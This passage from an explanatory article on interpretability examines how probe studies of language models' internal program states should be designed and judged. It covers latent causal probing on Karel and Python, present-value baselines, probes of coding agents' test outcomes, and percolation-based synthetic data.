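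Python programs can also have many variables, including lists of any length, so the full state quickly becomes too large for one probe. Researchers often choose a single variable and probe for its final value at the end of the prompt. This avoids having to match states to tokens, but it leaves the intermediate states untested, and they were the main reason to use Karel.

### Programmers are part of the causal graph

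Unlike Karel's random generator, programmers choose each line for its effect, so the semantics of the language influences which programs exist.

Karel's programs are random, so they stay the same when the meaning of an instruction changes. For Python, the researcher has to decide how programmers would respond to the change. Suppose + meant subtraction and − meant addition. If programmers kept writing the same programs, most of them would give wrong results. If programmers adapted completely, the new corpus would be the old one with + and − exchanged, and comments, textbooks and every other text about arithmetic in the training data would have to change too. For a change that is not a simple exchange, such as making division always round up, nobody can say what programmers would have written.

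A researcher could still generate random Python programs, run them with + and − swapped, and train a second probe on the same activations. This would give a mediated measurement, but without a known alternative corpus, the researcher couldn't prove that the swapped semantics is a valid baseline.

Names and comments also give clues about a program's results. A model can guess what a function called `count_vowels` returns without following its code. In *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026), a language model turned execution traces into plain-English explanations. Its instructions included a warning that bugs could make the code "NOT do what the names suggest". Random names in the test programs prevent a probe from exploiting such clues, but they don't change what the model learned from meaningful names during training.

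The program states may not be latent, because some models' training text includes them. According to *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026), the model presented in *CWM* was the first with publicly available parameters to train on Python execution traces at large scale. These traces print the values of variables line by line, so finding those values in the model's activations would not show that it had inferred something the text left out. If a developer doesn't publish its training data, outside researchers can't tell whether its model was also trained on such traces.

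### Properties with no alternative SCM

Jin and Rinard acknowledge that there may be no second SCM for a property such as part of speech. If "noun" is only a label that linguists apply to finished sentences, relabelling "dog" as an adverb does not change the corpus, so no valid baseline can reveal a positive effect of training.

Whether a property has this problem depends on how the text was generated. Suppose a researcher writes an artificial grammar that first draws a sequence of categories, such as article, noun and verb, and then picks a word from a list for each. The category is a cause of the text. Swapping two words between lists changes the corpus, and the swap is as symmetric as swapping two Karel actions if the words are equally common within their lists and the lists are equally common in sentences. The method would then work for parts of speech in that language, but the result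 would not carry over to English, because no one knows the process that generates English text.

### When the answer may already be in the prompt

Without an alternative SCM, researchers need other ways to interpret a probe's accuracy. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* includes a test that shows how much the choice of method matters. It uses ordinary Python functions, which are reference solutions from MBPP and HumanEval, two collections of short programming exercises. The researchers ran the functions with a tracer and trained probes on four code models to predict the final value of a variable. The models themselves gave the right value 70 to 75% of the time.

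| Baseline | What the guesser knows | Baseline accuracy | Probe accuracy relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | The ten values possible in the test | 10% | 2.8 to 3.7 times, with three of four models above the required 2 times |
| Present values | The values that appear in this prompt | About 31% | 0.9 to 1.2 times |

A baseline of 31% corresponds to about three candidate values per prompt. If a program contains the numbers 3, 5 and 8, and one of them is the answer, a probe that detects only which numbers are present can guess correctly a third of the time without any information about the program's execution. That is enough to beat the vocabulary baseline easily. Against the stricter baseline, the 95% confidence interval included chance for all four models.

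The probes predicted the correct value more often than the most recent one (0.25 versus 0.12), so they were not just picking up the last number in the text. But they still did no better than guessing among the values present.

The same approach had worked on a simpler problem, in which the prompt states the correct answer and the model only has to retrieve it. In *Legible Failures* (2026), the prompt assigns a task to each of several entities, adds distracting text, and asks for one entity's task. When the models answered incorrectly, probes still beat the present-values baseline by 19.6 percentage points on average.

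The researchers also tested the probes by intervention. They pushed a model's activations away from its wrong answer and towards the value the probe had decoded, then checked whether the answer became correct. The wrong-content control pushes towards wrong content. If the decoded value is what repairs the answer, this control should do harm, and it did in all 18 runs on synthetic tasks.

On executed Python, wrong content repaired some answers in every model. In the model with the cleanest results, the decoded value worked better than wrong content (0.49 against 0.33), but much of the apparent repair did not depend on having the right value. Any push away from a wrong answer may help when there are only about three candidates, though the researchers did not test this.

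In their other tests, probes decoded information stated in the prompt much more easily than the result of a computation. In a task about objects that move between boxes, probes recovered the initial contents with 54 to 87% accuracy but the updated contents with only 0 to 29%. In a benchmark where models predict the output of a function, probes recovered the input at 12.7 to 16 times chance but the output at only 2.7 to 5.1 times chance.

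These failures do not prove that the models hold no computed states. The function-output test had only 7 to 12 wrong answers per model, below the minimum of 40 that the researchers had set in advance. Some targets also had too few possible values, such as an empty list or true and false. The same work's earlier test on tracked variables, whose answers were not in the prompt, did find values that the models failed to output. A decisive test on real code would need many errors and varied answers that do not appear in the prompt.

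### From short programs to whole repositories

Chen and colleagues probed for the results of generated Python programs with loops, branches and function calls. In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) studied coding agents, which are models that edit a real project's files, run its tests and revise their work over dozens of steps.

| | Chen and colleagues | Silva and colleagues |
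|---|---|---|
| Models | 16, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters | 2, with publicly available parameters |
| Material | 24,300 generated programs | 22,714 agent runs on 1,231 tasks |
| Property probed | The program's result, a single digit | Whether the code parses, passes all tests, fails fewer tests than at first, or breaks a test that used to pass |
| Source of labels | Running the program | Parsing or compiling the code and running its tests |
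| Controls | Random names, separate programs for training probes, matched pairs with and without loops | Shuffled labels, separate tasks for training and testing, transfer to another benchmark |
| Main probe result | 80% average accuracy at the best layer | AUC of up to 0.84 |

AUC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. Both studies get their labels by running programs, and neither has a model of the language models' training text. Chen and colleagues know exactly how their test programs were produced, but that knowledge gives them no information about the training corpus.

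Their 80% average includes average probe accuracies of 94.2% on programs that pass an input value along unchanged and 63.3% on nested function calls that also compute something. Programs of the first kind always contain their answer, so a present-values baseline would be especially useful for them. The possible digits are also not equally common, which makes guessing easier. In the first 15% of layers, average accuracy already ranged from 20 to 72%, depending on the model and task.

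Chen and colleagues train probes and also transfer the activations at the last token into a second run of the same model, which contains the question but not the code. The remaining layers then produce an answer. In their main model, a linear probe found the correct answer on average 10.7 layers before both methods succeeded at the same layer, or about 38% of the model's depth.

The first correct layer is a generous measure, because the probe has many chances to be right. The main model has 28 layers, and 28 independent guesses among ten digits would include at least one correct guess in

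1 − 0.9^28 ≈ 95%

of programs. Predictions at neighbouring layers are not independent, so this calculation exaggerates the problem. Chen and colleagues also repeated their analysis, requiring correct predictions at two or three layers in a row, and the average gap stayed at about ten layers.

Removing a loop simplifies the causal graph, but in their tests it made the task harder for the main model, which is surprising given the Karel results. In 35.5% of programs with loops and 28.0% of those without, both methods found the answer at the same layer and the model then wrote it. (These figures exclude the 1.6% of programs for which the probe never found the answer.) Programmers seldom copy a line four times when they could write a loop, so the model may have been trained on fewer examples of the straight-line form. An SCM of the test programs can't show whether this is the reason, because it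 doesn't describe the training corpus.

Silva and colleagues trained probes to predict whether the code passes all tests, and these reached AUCs of 0.73 to 0.83. Probes trained on one benchmark and tested on the other still reached 0.65 to 0.78, which is evidence that the result is not specific to a single benchmark. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored 0.50.

However, shuffling labels also removes patterns that have nothing to do with the program state. Before an agent's first edit, the code can't fail fewer tests than at the start or break a test that used to pass, so both labels are always negative. A probe could therefore beat chance just by detecting whether the agent has edited anything yet. Shuffling labels only among activations from the same stage of a run would control for this.

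The agents also run tests themselves, which puts the results in their context. A probe may therefore be picking up reported test failures rather than the model's own assessment of the code. None of the three controls rules this out. Comparing the probe's predictions after an edit but before the next test run would help separate the two.

Surface clues may explain some of the other results too. On the benchmark with several programming languages, the probe for whether the code parses already scored 0.73–0.76 after the first layer, close to its best scores of 0.74–0.78. It failed to transfer to the other benchmark, where nearly all the code parses. The probe may have learned which languages or projects tend to have errors. The probes for whether the code passes all tests improved much more, from 0.59–0.66 after the first layer to 0.73–0.83 in the middle layers.

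Silva and colleagues also report that probes predict the outcome of edits up to about 25 steps ahead. For one model, the AUC for predicting whether the code would pass all tests fell from about 0.77 for the current code to 0.55 at 25 steps on the first benchmark, and from 0.82 to 0.65 on the second. But the agents made only 3.5 edits per run on average, and the median run had 52 steps, so the code often stays the same for many steps. A probe that only detects whether the current code passes can therefore predict whether later code will. These results need the same baseline as the predictions of future states in Karel, which is a best guess from the exact current state. On the second benchmark, the AUC was still about 0.60 at 50 steps, which may partly reflect which tasks are easy.

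### Making synthetic data more realistic

If real text lacks a known SCM, researchers can instead try to make synthetic data more like real data. *Critical Percolation as a Synthetic Data Model for Interpretability* (Brill and Carlson, 2026) proposes data with a hierarchy of latent variables. The data is based on percolation theory, which studies the clusters formed by randomly filled sites on a lattice. At a critical density, clusters of all sizes occur, and their numbers follow a power law, with many small clusters and a few huge ones.

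Each site in a cluster becomes a data point, and each point starts as a group of its own. The procedure merges neighbouring groups in random order until one group remains. Every group, including the single points, has a latent variable with a random value from a normal distribution. The number a network has to predict for a point combines the values of all the groups that contain it:

y = (z_0 + z_1 + ... + z_d) / √(d + 1)

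z_0 is the value for the whole cluster, z_d is the value for the point itself, and the others are the values for the groups in between. Suppose the whole cluster has the value 0.3, a pair within it has 1.0, and the two points in that pair, A and B, have −0.4 and 0.5. The target for A is then (0.3 + 1.0 − 0.4) / √3 ≈ 0.52, and the target for B is (0.3 + 1.0 + 0.5) / √3 ≈ 1.04.

The hierarchy resembles a classification in which a dog is a mammal and a mammal is an animal. It has far more levels than there are probed features in Karel. Brill and Carlson calculate that a random point in a cluster of size s has an expected √(πs/2) merges, or about 560 for their cluster of 200,000 points. Some of the latent variables affect nearly the whole cluster and others only a few points. The clusters are sparse and have a low intrinsic dimension of four, meaning that the points fill far less of the space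 than its number of coordinates suggests. Brill and Carlson argue that natural data has all these properties.

They trained small networks to predict the targets from the points' coordinates. On the single large cluster, the network explained 94% of the variation, compared with 51% for a linear model. Linear probes predicted the latent values with less error from the network's activations than from the raw coordinates. The advantage was smaller for the more influential groups, which may be easier to recognise from the coordinates alone. There was no clear layer-to-layer progression of the kind one might expect if the network added up the hierarchy step by step.

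Even when the latent values are known, the data may not determine them. In the example, both targets stay the same if the pair's value rises from 1.0 to 1.5 and the values of A and B each fall by 0.5. The same is true of any group and the two groups that formed it. In Jin and Rinard's terms, these values are free unless the learner assumes something about their distribution, and even then it can only estimate them. Brill and Carlson do not discuss this, but it means that some probe error is not a defect in the network.

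The probes may also contribute to the result, because training and validation points share latent variables. A probe can therefore learn from its labels which value goes with each region of the data. Comparing with raw coordinates only partly controls for this, since a network could make the regions easier to recognise without representing the values.

Latent causal probing offers a stricter control that their paper does not include. A researcher could keep the points and the hierarchy, draw new values for all the latent variables, and train a second probe to predict the new values from the same activations. The original and new values come from the same distribution and are interchangeable, so both conditions for a valid baseline hold on average over such draws. If the probe for the original values did better, the network's training must have contributed to the difference.

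Brill and Carlson's data still lack much of what makes text difficult. The inputs are lists of coordinates and the outputs are single numbers, so the data have no tokens and no order of events. Their networks are not language models. The hierarchy describes which groups contain which points but not how parts combine into a whole, as words do in a sentence. The latent values are fixed from the start, whereas a program changes its state at every step. Brill and Carlson suggest extending the model to tokens, and to denser clusters that contain loops, which might represent overlapping concepts.
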